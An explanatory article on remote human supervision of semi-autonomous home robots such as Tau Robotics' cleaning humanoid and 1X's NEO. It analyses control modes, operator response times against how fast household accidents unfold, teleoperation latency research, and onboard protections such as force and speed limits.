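# Remote human supervision of semi-autonomous robots in private homes

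## How remotely supervised home robots work

A remotely supervised home robot does chores in a private home while a remote operator outside the home watches it, steers it or responds to its requests for help over a network. The operator can also instruct or stop the robot. In 2026 at least two companies offered cleaning visits of this kind in San Francisco, and others began selling robots for customers to keep. Operators finish the housework that the robots cannot yet do alone, and they are supposed to keep a heavy machine with moving arms from hurting people or breaking things. How well they can prevent injuries and damage depends on how the robot works and which part of it they control.

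### A cleaning visit in San Francisco

Staff from Tau Robotics, a start-up that opened its cleaning service in late July 2026, carry a humanoid robot to the customer's home for each appointment, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). An adult must stay home throughout, and the company accepts no lockboxes or door codes. Anyone present can stop the visit, but the customer then loses the fee unless Tau decides to refund it. The operator has the controls at a station in Tau's own facility, so the resident cannot operate the robot.

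Tau's robot stands about four and a half feet tall and has 3D-printed claws for hands, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a reporter's two bookings. Antennae on its head connect it to Tau's headquarters. Cameras on its head and both wrists give the operator a continuous first-person view, as KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) describes, and the operator looks through them with virtual-reality goggles. The operator can talk to the household through a speaker but cannot hear replies or shouted warnings, because Tau has disabled the robot's microphones.

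How much the robot does by itself is harder to determine, because Tau has described it in several ways. Tau tells customers in its terms that "A person is controlling it." Its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told KTVU that a human operator and AI control each humanoid jointly. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, published about a month after the launch, describes technicians supervising the AI and stepping in when the robot gets stuck. Koch told CBS that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly direct such things. By November, his co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl was saying that it could vacuum and mop without human help. Both statements may be true, since a robot can be able to vacuum a floor without knowing which floor needs it. For beds and laundry, the robot still needs a pilot to perform the motions while sensors relay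 them for it to copy.

At launch, an hour with one robot cost $30. By November, Newsroom America reports, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning with two robots, or $100 for a single visit. KTVU's description of one operator per visit dates from the one-robot service. Customers also give Tau the recordings, which it uses to train its AI. The reporter's first visit ended early because the robot repeatedly stalled. The second went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then, which is enough to show that people will pay for the service but far too few to estimate how often it hurts anyone.

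### NEO and its booked sessions

1X Technologies, a Norwegian-American company, sells NEO, a humanoid robot five and a half feet tall, for $20,000 or $499 a month on subscription. Under the plan Fortune (2025) described when pre-orders opened, customers book sessions in an app and list the chores they want a remote operator to do. For anything complicated, such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras in an "expert session." Unlike the robot in a Tau visit, NEO stays in the house after the expert logs off, which matters for oversight.

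1X first promised deliveries of NEO for 2026, but it is unclear whether they have begun. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, for the Polish magazine CHIP, that NEO would reach American homes at the end of the year, at first under operators' control. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian article from late October, says in its headline that humanoids have finally arrived in apartments, but its summary says only that NEO is on sale and works under an operator in a headset. Neither article establishes that a paying customer has a working NEO at home, so what follows about NEO is based on demonstrations and the company's plans.

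### From the cameras to the motors

A humanoid robot's cameras capture images of the room, and sensors in its joints measure where its limbs are. A learned program, called a policy, combines this information with a request such as "wipe the counter" and computes where the hands should go over the next moment. A balance controller then works out what each joint must do to get the hands there without the robot toppling, and the motors apply the force.

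The lower stages have to run faster because a robot that starts to tip has little time to correct itself. In Helix, a system that the humanoid maker Figure described in 2025, a large model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, while a smaller network issues movements for the upper body 200 times a second. Other makers divide the work differently, but placing slow interpretation above fast control is common.

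A human command can enter this chain at more than one level. An operator who chooses the hallway for vacuuming supplies the instruction, and the policy determines the robot's movements. When the same operator folds a shirt through the robot, the headset and hand controllers measure the operator's movements, which replace the policy's output. A stop command overrides both the policy and the operator's movements and starts a programmed routine. At Tau, this routine makes the robot lie down on the floor.

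The operator almost never controls the robot's balance. A person wearing a headset can't feel the robot's weight shift and reacts slowly compared with a control loop that runs hundreds of times a second. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes a demonstration in which NEO walked through a dining room and kitchen on its own while a technician spoke for it and guided its hands with a headset and two joysticks. Even when a person directs every gesture, then, the robot may be standing and walking by itself, and the operator can't steady it if it trips.

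The operator's movements are also used for training. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau logs the video, depth measurements, robot telemetry and every motion the operator sends, and feeds all of it to its AI. When an operator folds a shirt remotely, for example, the recording helps train the next version of the policy.

### Three jobs for one operator

Engineers distinguish three ways of dividing the work between a robot and its remote operator. In one of them, teleoperation, the operator directly controls the robot's movements, often with a headset and hand controllers. When a robot makes a bed during a Tau visit, for example, the operator mimes pulling a sheet and the robot repeats the movement with the real one.

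In supervisory control, the robot does the task while the operator sets goals, watches and intervenes. For example, the operator can choose a room for the robot to vacuum, then watch the camera feed in case a cable or a cat gets in the way.

In remote assistance, the operator does not watch continuously and responds only when the robot requests help. Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics, comes close to this arrangement. New Atlas reports that a human teleoperator steps in at the last stage of a fold to make it neat. Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* describes a similar arrangement at the cleaning company Gatsby, where a remote operator may take control during harder parts of a job if the robot meets something it cannot manage. Either service counts as remote assistance only if nobody watches between requests. This determines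 who would see a toddler walk in. A teleoperator would already be watching, a supervisor should be, and an assistant would see the child only if the robot's software detected a problem and requested help.

An operator can switch between several of these modes of control within minutes on a single visit. A Tau operator may steer the robot up a flight of stairs, let it vacuum the landing, and then control its hands directly to make a bed. The label on the service is therefore a poor guide to what the operator was doing when something went wrong. An operator who has been watching for twenty minutes may first have to work out where the robot's arm is and what it is holding, which an operator who has just been steering already knows.

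### How capable the robots are

Home robots need remote operators because they still can't do some tasks on their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed robots' reliability, speed and cost on concrete tasks in 2026. It found that companies had deployed autonomous navigation commercially, for example in food delivery and warehouse transport, but that most household tasks had not reached that stage. Robots have more trouble handling objects that differ from one kitchen to the next than they do getting around.

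The most advanced systems learn from human demonstrations. They can manage even complicated jobs that were part of their training, but will very probably fail at a job that was not, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), another summary of that magazine's reporting. Performance on unfamiliar chores is improving but still falls short. π0.7, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task.

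A robot's success rate on household chores is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. A strict rule counts only whole tasks that the robot finishes without human intervention. Under this rule, a robot gets no credit if it clears most of a table and then stops, or if it clears the whole table only because someone intervened to stop its arm. The resulting rate is a fair measure of how often the robot could have done without help.

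A robot with a respectable success rate can still be far from cleaning a home unattended. Suppose a robot completes half of its tasks without help, and each visit consists of five independent tasks. It would fail at an average of 2.5 tasks per visit and complete all five in about one visit out of 32. Real tasks are not independent, since a dark or cluttered flat makes all of them harder at once, so this calculation gives only a rough estimate of the operator's workload. It also doesn't measure danger, because a plate left in the sink and an arm that somebody had to stop each count as one failure, though only the second bears on safety.

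Low success rates have the useful side effect of keeping operators busy. If a robot failed only once a month, its operator would get much less practice and have much less reason to watch the screen.

### What makes oversight meaningful

A connected operator provides meaningful oversight of a home robot only if they can notice a developing harm, understand it, act in time and have the action take effect.

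To prevent harm, a remote operator must notice a problem, understand it, and have both the time and the means to fix it. The dripping taps on the second Tau visit show how these conditions can fail. With the microphones off, the operator could notice the drip only if a camera faced the tap and the picture was sharp enough to show falling water. The operator then had to tell a tap left open from a wet sponge draining into the sink. There was plenty of time, because a drip takes hours to do damage, but the robot could turn off the tap only if its claw could grip and turn the handle. When a child runs towards the robot, time is the difficulty. Any operator who is looking will notice the child and grasp the danger at once, but a command may not arrive and stop the arm before the child gets there.

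To prevent a harm, the operator must notice it developing, understand it, and send a command in time, and the robot must then carry out that command. Small failure rates compound across these steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones have succeeded, the operator prevents only about 66% of harms. These figures are hypothetical, but the example illustrates why a company can improve its video feed and see no change in accidents because the problem was in its network.

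The idea has a history in the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners asked for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

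Neither condition requires a person to control the robot directly. A robot could satisfy tracking with nobody watching if its designers cared about keeping its arm away from children and built it to do so reliably. An operator who has a stop button but doesn't know what the robot will do next could satisfy neither condition. The account is more useful for analyzing responsibility than for determining whether a particular operator could have prevented an injury on a particular evening.

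In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. For someone supervising a home robot remotely, the knowledge requirement includes noticing and understanding a problem, and causal power includes acting in time and having an effect. These last two are worth treating separately because a network can deliver an otherwise effective command too late.

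The other two requirements, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the operator as a worker. An exhausted operator may lack self-control. An operator paid by the number of finished chores may lack fitting intentions and let the robot carry on when it would be wiser to stop it. The four practical conditions assume that the operator is rested and well-meaning, and the employer is responsible for providing such an operator.

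### What the operator is for

Companies and critics disagree about why the operator is there. 1X and Tau see remote operation as a step toward autonomy. Robots need examples to learn from, and as Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, a page by one of Tau's investors, puts it, "There is no web full of robots doing housework." Paid visits produce those examples in the homes where the robot will later work. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, said in an interview quoted by Gizmodo, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." On this view, the operator does the housework while training the robot, and is needed less as the robot learns. Koch expects Tau to phase its technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

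Remote supervision is a temporary step toward autonomy only if more demonstrations eventually yield a reliable robot, and researchers disagree about whether they will. Jonathan Hurst of the robot maker Agility Robotics calls the premise fundamentally flawed, according to Newsroom America, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded for language do not work for robotics. The sweet potato example is weak evidence that more demonstrations will produce a reliable robot.

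The trade publication The Robot Report has carried a different view, in which remote operation is a lasting form of remote work. A cleaner could work in a home without travelling to it, much as a call-centre worker serves customers in another city. Weinzierl's own case for Tau fits this view. She points out that cleaning has high turnover and a high risk of injury, and remote operation removes much of the physical strain even if the robot never learns to work alone. The Gadgeteer notes that a teleoperated service needs more operators as it grows, and that Tau has not explained how a $30 visit can keep paying for an hour of an operator's time. A company that expects remote operation to be temporary can treat the operator's wage as a training cost. If the work is permanent, the price must always cover that wage, which gives the company an incentive to have each operator watch more robots.

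Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that a remote operator makes current robots safe enough. He told CBS News that humanoids remain relatively clumsy even with remote human help, and that "you wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby." He said they are heavier than they look and can fall over, and that a robot trying to get back up may thrash and hit someone nearby. Its grippers can also pinch a person who tries to pick it up.

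Koch replies that Tau's technicians watch for people coming too close and can shut the robot down. This partly answers the objection, since an operator who sees a child in the doorway can stop the robot while the child is still some distance away. But the accidents Goldberg describes begin with the robot's balance, which the operator does not control. If the robot loses its footing and the balance controller fails to recover, the robot may already be falling by the time the operator sees the picture tilt in the goggles.

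## Working out how much time the operator has

A company can check whether a remote operator could act soon enough by comparing time to harm with response time. Time to harm runs from the first visible sign of a hazard to the injury or damage, and response time runs from that same sign until the robot has stopped. If response time is longer than time to harm, a more attentive operator would not help. The company then has to slow the robot down, keep people away from it or rely on protections built into the robot.

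### How fast household accidents happen

Home robots have not been used enough to produce useful accident records, so the times below come from simple physics and assumed distances and speeds.

| Hazard | Assumptions | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot falls over | A rigid pole as tall as Tau's robot or NEO tips from rest at a 10-degree lean | 0.9 to 1.0 s |
| The gripper pinches a hand | Jaws 12 cm apart close at 10 cm/s on a hand 2 cm thick | 1.0 s |
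| The arm knocks a kettle off the counter | The arm starts 0.5 m away and moves at 0.5 m/s; the kettle drops 0.9 m | 1.4 s |
| A child walks up to the moving arm | The child starts 3 m away and walks at 1 m/s | 3 s |
| A tap left running floods the kitchen | Water at 6 litres a minute fills a plugged 15-litre sink | 2.5 min |
| The resident takes the wrong medicine | The robot carries the wrong box 10 m at 0.5 m/s; the resident takes a dose 10 minutes later | about 10 min |

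The calculation for the fall treats the robot as a uniform pole of length L pivoting at its foot. At an angle θ from vertical, gravity gives the pole an angular acceleration of (3g/2L) sin θ, so the fall starts slowly and speeds up. From a 10-degree lean, a pole the height of Tau's robot (1.37 metres) reaches the floor in about 0.9 seconds, and one the height of NEO in about 1.0 second. A real robot may already be moving when it starts to tip, and would then fall faster. It would also hit a person standing beside it before reaching the floor.

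The deadline for stopping the robot can come well before the harm. The kettle lands 1.4 seconds after the arm starts moving, but the operator has to stop the arm within the first second, before it touches the kettle, because no command can stop the kettle once it is falling.

For slower hazards, the time the operator has depends heavily on the people in the home. A child running at 2 m/s covers three metres in 1.5 seconds, and a resident who swallows a pill as soon as the robot hands it over leaves the operator well under a minute. Lack of time is rarely why an operator fails to catch the wrong medicine, though. More often, the label isn't facing a camera or the operator doesn't know which medicine the resident needs.

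### Adding up the operator's response

The response has seven stages. A camera captures an image and the robot encodes it as video, the network carries the video to the operator, and the operator's computer decodes and displays it. The operator notices the hazard and decides what to do. The command then travels back over the network, and the motors brake:

response time = capture and encoding + network + display + noticing + deciding + return network + braking

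Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Companies often quote only the network delay, which can leave out a large part of the total. The experiment in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* used 70 milliseconds (ms) as the typical delay for remote surgery within one country. The network round trip took 20 ms, and encoding and decoding the video took the other 50.

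Assume that an alert operator is already watching, the picture takes 150 ms to get from the robot's camera to the operator's eyes, and a stop command takes 150 ms to get back. If the operator needs 0.7 to 1.0 seconds to notice the danger, decide and press the button, the command takes effect 1.0 to 1.3 seconds after the hazard appears. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.5 to 0.65 metres in that time. Braking at 2.5 m/s² takes another 0.2 seconds and 5 centimetres. A robot that lies down when it receives a stop command, as Tau's does, keeps moving for longer.

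This operator is too late to prevent the fall or the pinched hand, and also too late for the kettle, except perhaps with the quickest reaction and a little luck. The operator has about a second and a half to spare with the walking child, but almost no time to spare with the running child. The assumed reaction time is optimistic, because people tend to take over more slowly after watching passively for a while.

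The calculation is different if the robot has to call the operator first. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has staff who answer questions from its cars. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that the average time between sending a request and getting an answer is "a matter of seconds". Markey's office published the letter in the same file as the other companies' replies. The first document in that file is Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

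If a home robot's operator needs five seconds to accept the call and take in the room, the total comes to 6.0 to 6.3 seconds with the same network and reaction times as before. An arm that kept moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 3.0 to 3.15 metres in that time, which is farther than most kitchens allow. These figures assume that the robot recognized the hazard immediately and that an operator was free. An operator who is called can deal with the tap and probably the medicine, but for hazards that develop faster, the robot must stop by itself before it calls for help.

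The same calculation can be reversed to find a safe speed for the arm. If people may come within 30 centimetres of the arm and the response takes 1.3 seconds, the arm must move no faster than about 0.23 m/s, and a little slower to allow for braking. Slower movement makes the chores take longer, but it gives the operator more time than any network improvement could. The return signal takes only 0.15 of the 1.3 seconds, so even an instant return link would cut the response time by less than an eighth.

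### Steering through a delay

Besides postponing a stop, delay makes the robot's claw harder to control. In teleoperation, the operator watches the claw and continually corrects its position, but a delayed picture shows where it was a moment ago. If the claw appears to be short of the cup, the operator pushes it further, although it may already have arrived. The claw overshoots, the operator pulls it back too far, and it swings back and forth around the cup. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* explains in control theory terms that delay limits the bandwidth of the loop, meaning how quickly the operator can make corrections without destabilizing it.

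Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied signal delay with space exploration in mind. For *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), they had people grasp a small block with a simple remote manipulator while the signal arrived up to 3.2 seconds late. Sheridan and Ferrell could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements they made without one. Ferrell explained why in a follow-up, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965). Most operators had spontaneously stopped steering continuously. They made a short movement, waited to see the result, and then made the next one, a strategy engineers call move-and-wait.

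Move-and-wait makes the cost of delay easy to estimate. In simplified form,

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × (round-trip delay + reaction time)

If a task takes 20 seconds without delay and requires ten waits, and the operator needs 0.2 seconds to react after each one, the task will take 32 seconds with a one-second round-trip delay and 57 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

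Ferrell's manipulator could do little more than slide and grasp. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (1970), Sheridan's student Black repeated the test with an arm that moved much as a human arm does. He created a delay of 3.5 seconds by running videotape through two recorders in a row. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg. All three adopted move-and-wait without instruction, and each wait added slightly more time than the delay. The delay hindered precise positioning most, because that took many small moves with a wait after each.

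Black also recorded two difficulties that would matter in a kitchen. The operators' hands drifted while they waited, since even breathing moved the controls. They also sometimes pressed the claw hard against the table for several rounds of moving and waiting without realizing it, because Black had switched off the force feedback. Black tested only three people, but the result agrees with Ferrell's and comes from a more realistic arm.

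Move-and-wait works because a block stays where it is while the operator waits. A dog or a toddler may move in that time, so an operator who is good at putting away dishes over a slow connection may still be unable to keep the arm clear of a moving person. In 1967, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed dealing with long delays through supervisory control, in which the machine makes the fast corrections locally.

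### How much delay people can handle

Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran the experiment closest to present-day home robots. In *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*, 21 people steered a robot arm that copied the movements of their own arm, much as Tau's and 1X's operators do. The system's shortest response time was about 90 ms, and the researchers raised it to 250, 500 and 750 ms. Participants had a minute to put two foam blocks in a toy bin, and none of them managed it at 500 or 750 ms.

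The team also tested a robot that began moving promptly but moved slowly, and so lagged by about the same amount. People traced a line at least as accurately with it as with the full-speed robot, although they took longer. When the robot started late instead, they resorted to starting and stopping, and they overshot more as the delay grew. This supports slowing a home robot down when its connection is poor, because the operator gains time before a collision and loses little control.

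These participants stood behind the robot and could see it directly, so the only delay was between their hand and the arm. A remote operator also waits for the video, so the comparable figure is the round-trip delay. A connection with 150 ms of delay in each direction (300 ms in total) therefore falls between the two lower settings, and one with 250 ms in each direction (500 ms in total) reaches the level at which nobody cleared the toys. However, the participants were novices who had practised one to three times, and professionals would probably do better.

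Surgeons report higher limits. The review *Communication Requirements in 5G-Enabled Healthcare Applications* describes tests over links between two Canadian cities, in which delay had no pronounced effect until the round trip exceeded 400 ms, and surgeons could tolerate at most about 600 ms. The field has no consensus, according to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*. It reports that needle exercises on a simulator went well when the delay was under 200 ms, while other work found that people failed to complete tasks beyond 800 ms. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask whether current clinical claims are too optimistic.

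The studies disagree partly because each team counted different things as failure. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight advisors and eight trainee surgeons operated on pigs with added delays of up to 200 ms. Operating times did not differ significantly, but the advisors tended to give lower ratings once the delay reached 150 ms. The limit also depends on the target. In pilot work for the 70-ms surgical experiment, the threshold appeared to be between 100 and 200 ms when the surroundings were moving. That is stricter than most of the other limits, and the moving surroundings are closer to conditions in a home with children.

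*Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* shows most directly how delay affects operators who can't wait. People guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. When they chose their own pace, they began pausing between movements at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but made them slow. When the researchers then set the pace, accuracy fell substantially beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish within the 90 seconds allowed. A threshold measured with unhurried operators is therefore a poor guide to performance in an emergency, when the hazard limits how long the operator can take.

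NASA funded early research at Stanford University on driving with a delay. *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay* (Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn, 1966) tested a display that predicted where a vehicle would go. Thirty people steered the vehicle along a course at two to five miles an hour with a 2.6-second delay. Such a display can show where the operator's commands will take a robot, but it can't show a child who comes through the door after the camera captured the picture.

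For modern cars, people often cite a threshold of 300 ms, which comes from a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. In February, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to car companies that this latency "can reduce driving performance." In its March report, the office said the same latency could make remote driving dangerous, which is a stronger claim. Neither claim applies directly to a robot that moves at half a metre per second beside a person.

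### Asking operators whether the delay bothers them

Operators might be able to say when a connection is too slow. Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *From Canada to Japan*. Twenty-four people at the University of Waterloo in Canada used virtual-reality controllers to move a bottle 40 centimetres with each of two robots. One robot was in the same room, although participants watched it on a screen. The other was about 10,000 kilometres away in Japan, and the connection's latency averaged about one second and sometimes rose higher.

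Twenty-three participants (96%) completed the task with the local robot, but only 18 (75%) did with the remote one. The questionnaires showed no significant difference in workload or in how responsive and safe the two robots seemed, though participants rated the remote robot as less competent, a small but statistically significant difference. The team still concluded that teleoperation over such distances may be a viable alternative to local control.

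The distance may not have caused that gap, because the robots were different models and gripped different bottles in different ways. For the same reason, the similar questionnaire answers can't establish that distance makes no difference, and with only 24 people, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The study does show that novices can find a one-second delay tolerable during a simple task with a stationary object. It did not test whether they could stop the robot in time to protect someone. A researcher stood beside each robot with an emergency button, and most homes will have nobody to do that.

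The participants also thought they were somewhat less likely to harm a bystander with the robot in Japan than with the one in the room. The difference was not significant, but it would be worrying if it held up, because the remote robot was harder to stop quickly. A company should measure how long its operators take to stop the robot and treat their opinion of the connection separately.

### Latency in driverless-car fleets

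The best public figures for working services come from driverless cars. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about the remote staff who assist their vehicles, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), gives their answers.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | no figure |
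| Nuro | 200 ms | no figure |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | no figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | no figure |
| Zoox | no figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | no figure | no figure |

Calculating how soon an operator can stop a robot requires the delay in both directions, because the connection with the longest one-way delay may not have the longest round trip. Motional's one-way delay of 300 ms is the highest in the table, but its round trip takes only 380 ms. If Waymo's link to its centres abroad takes 250 ms each way, its round trip takes 500 ms.

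The senator had asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act once that person has decided. These times are more useful than network latency, but most of the millisecond figures measure something narrower. Waymo's letter defines latency as the time to transmit information, and explicitly excludes the time to assign and review a request. Including those stages gives the "matter of seconds", many times the 150 ms the company quotes publicly.

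No federal standard sets an acceptable latency for remote assistance of autonomous vehicles, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office found no research that identifies a dangerous level. The companies appear to be setting their own limits, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill with latency standards for these vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), but it would not cover home robots.

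### Averages, spikes and dropouts

May Mobility's two figures show why an average is a poor basis for a safety calculation. Suppose that a home robot's connection normally takes 150 ms each way but slows to 500 ms for one second in every thousand. The average rises by less than half a millisecond, but the connection is slow for 3.6 seconds of a one-hour visit. If a hazard appears then, the operator's command takes 1.7 to 2.0 seconds to take effect instead of 1.0 to 1.3, and the arm travels up to a metre in that time. The connection may also slow at a bad time, such as when the robot carries a full laundry basket into the room with the weakest Wi-Fi.

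Variable delay also makes steering harder. An operator can get used to a constant delay and learn how long to wait after each movement. When the delay keeps changing, they can't tell whether the claw has stopped or the picture is late. Laboratory results therefore tend to overstate how well an operator can steer over a real connection. For example, the surgical experiment that allowed 50 ms for video kept each delay constant and lost no data.

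During a dropout, the operator's response time has no upper limit. The operator may not notice the dropout, because a frozen picture of an empty hallway looks the same as a live one, so the display should show the age of the image and warn the operator when updates stop. The robot also has to detect the dropout and go into a safe stop, a state that it can reach without help and in which it is unlikely to cause harm.

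May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands. This rule makes sense for "close the gripper", because someone's fingers may have moved into the gap since the operator sent the command, but a robot should nearly always carry out a "stop" command, however late it arrives.

### Which household decisions can wait

Waymo argues that much of the concern about latency comes from a misunderstanding of its service. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote staff answer specific questions from the car, which keeps driving itself in the meantime and can use or reject the advice. McNamara's letter adds that the company has never used remote driving because it is "far more sensitive to latency", and that its staff are not there to help the car avoid collisions.

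The argument is sound for a car that has stopped at, for example, an unusual road closure and needs directions, because a quarter of a second makes no difference there. But the argument also assumes that the car will recognize bad advice, and the senator's office points to a case in which a car did not. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The office asks whether latency contributed but doesn't show that it did. A faster connection would not have helped if the assistant simply gave the wrong answer.

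In a home, Waymo's reply fits decisions about things that stay put while the robot waits. The robot can ask which drawer the socks belong in, whether a crumpled receipt is rubbish or whether a rug is safe to vacuum, and waiting ten seconds for an answer does no harm beyond the delay. The same is true of choosing between two medicine boxes, but the operator should take longer over it, and perhaps check with the resident, because a mistake would be much worse than a delay.

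The reply does not apply to an operator who guides the robot's hands as it pours hot water or works beside someone, or to Tau, where Koch relies on technicians to shut the robot down if people come too close. There the operator is part of the collision avoidance, which Waymo says its own staff do not do, so even milliseconds of delay matter in both directions.

Some questions sound like requests for advice but have answers that go out of date. If a robot carrying a pan asks whether the hallway is clear, an operator who has to be called may take six seconds to reply, twice as long as the child listed in the table needs to reach the arm. The hallway may no longer be clear by the time the robot moves, even if the operator judged the picture correctly, so the robot has to check again before it sets off.

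## Building protections that work without the operator

Some household accidents happen too fast for any remote operator to prevent. In the hazard table, a fall, a pinched hand and a falling kettle all take less than a second and a half, and an alert operator's stop command takes 1.0 to 1.3 seconds to reach the motors. The robot must also handle every hazard that arises while the connection is down. Protections for these cases must run on the robot and work regardless of what the policy or operator commands.

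### A collision in Santa Monica

Driverless cars already divide the work this way. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, when a nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The car braked by itself but still hit her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

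A car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres a second. If the braking had depended on a remote operator with the response time given above, the car would have travelled another 7.6 to 9.9 metres before slowing. The agent was useful afterwards, when someone had to summon help and find the car a better place to wait. The investigation is still open, so it is not yet known whether the car braked as early as it should have.

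The same division makes sense in a home, with two complications. A Tau operator could see an injured person on the floor but, with the microphones off, could not hear whether they wanted an ambulance. A humanoid may also fall over when it stops, unlike a car that stops in its lane.

### Making contact less harmful

The most dependable protection is a light robot, because low mass helps even when every onboard computer has failed. Humanoids weigh 66 kg on average, and nearly all have hard shells, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE. 1X is one of two exceptions to the hard shells, and its NEO weighs 30 kg, according to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*.

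If a robot's mass is spread evenly along its height, a fall from standing releases an energy of

E = mgL/2

where m is its mass, g is gravitational acceleration and L is its height. This gives about 530 joules for the average humanoid and 250 for NEO. But 250 joules is also the energy of a 5 kg weight dropped from five metres, so NEO needs its soft covering too, to spread the blow over a larger area and a longer time. Whatever the robot is carrying adds to the energy. Fortune reports that NEO sometimes falls over and that it can carry about 55 pounds (25 kg), which would nearly double the mass coming down.

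Speed limits reduce the harm from a moving arm. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an arm moving half as fast hits with a quarter of the energy. An arm with an effective mass of 3 kg carries about 0.4 joules at 0.5 m/s. That is a small fraction of the energy in a fall, but enough to do serious damage if the gripper is holding a knife.

Force limits protect fingers, but the robot needs some force to do its job. To keep a 1.5 kg pan from slipping, a gripper has to press on each side with about 15 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.5. A company can set a much lower limit while the gripper is closing and raise it only after the robot has confirmed what is between the jaws.

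The motor controllers should enforce these limits, so that neither a faulty policy nor a startled operator can exceed them. An operator without force feedback may press too hard without noticing, as the participants in Black's experiment did.

The robot detects contact by comparing the force each motor exerts with the force the movement should require. An unexpected difference suggests that the arm has hit something. If the robot reacts within 20 ms, gripper jaws closing at 10 cm/s move another 2 mm. An operator's command would arrive too late to stop them from closing on a person's hand. This method is less sensitive during the many chores that involve hard contact. A robot scrubbing a pan needs a higher threshold than one dusting a shelf, so it is slower to detect a hand in the way.

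### Keeping away from people and dangerous things

Onboard sensors can also stop the arm before it touches anyone. If the robot needs 0.1 seconds to detect a person and 0.2 seconds to brake, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 10 cm before it stops, and a child walking towards it covers 30 cm. The robot must therefore start to react when the child is at least 40 cm away. If the stop depends on the remote operator, the same calculation gives 1.75 to 2.2 metres, and many kitchens are too small for a child to stay that far from the arm without leaving the room.

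Mobile robots in warehouses protect people mainly by keeping their distance. Tech Briefs explains that this is harder for humanoids, because they have to touch things to be useful. A robot that hands someone a cup has to come within reach of them. It can slow down as it approaches, but it can't stop whenever someone is nearby.

Some objects and areas, such as knives, medicines and the nursery, are dangerous enough to put off limits to the robot. A ban on an area is easier to enforce, because the robot only has to track its position on a map of the home. To avoid a forbidden object, the robot has to recognize it, which may not be possible if, for example, a knife is under a tea towel. Both kinds of ban should also apply to the operator, so that an operator in a hurry cannot override them.

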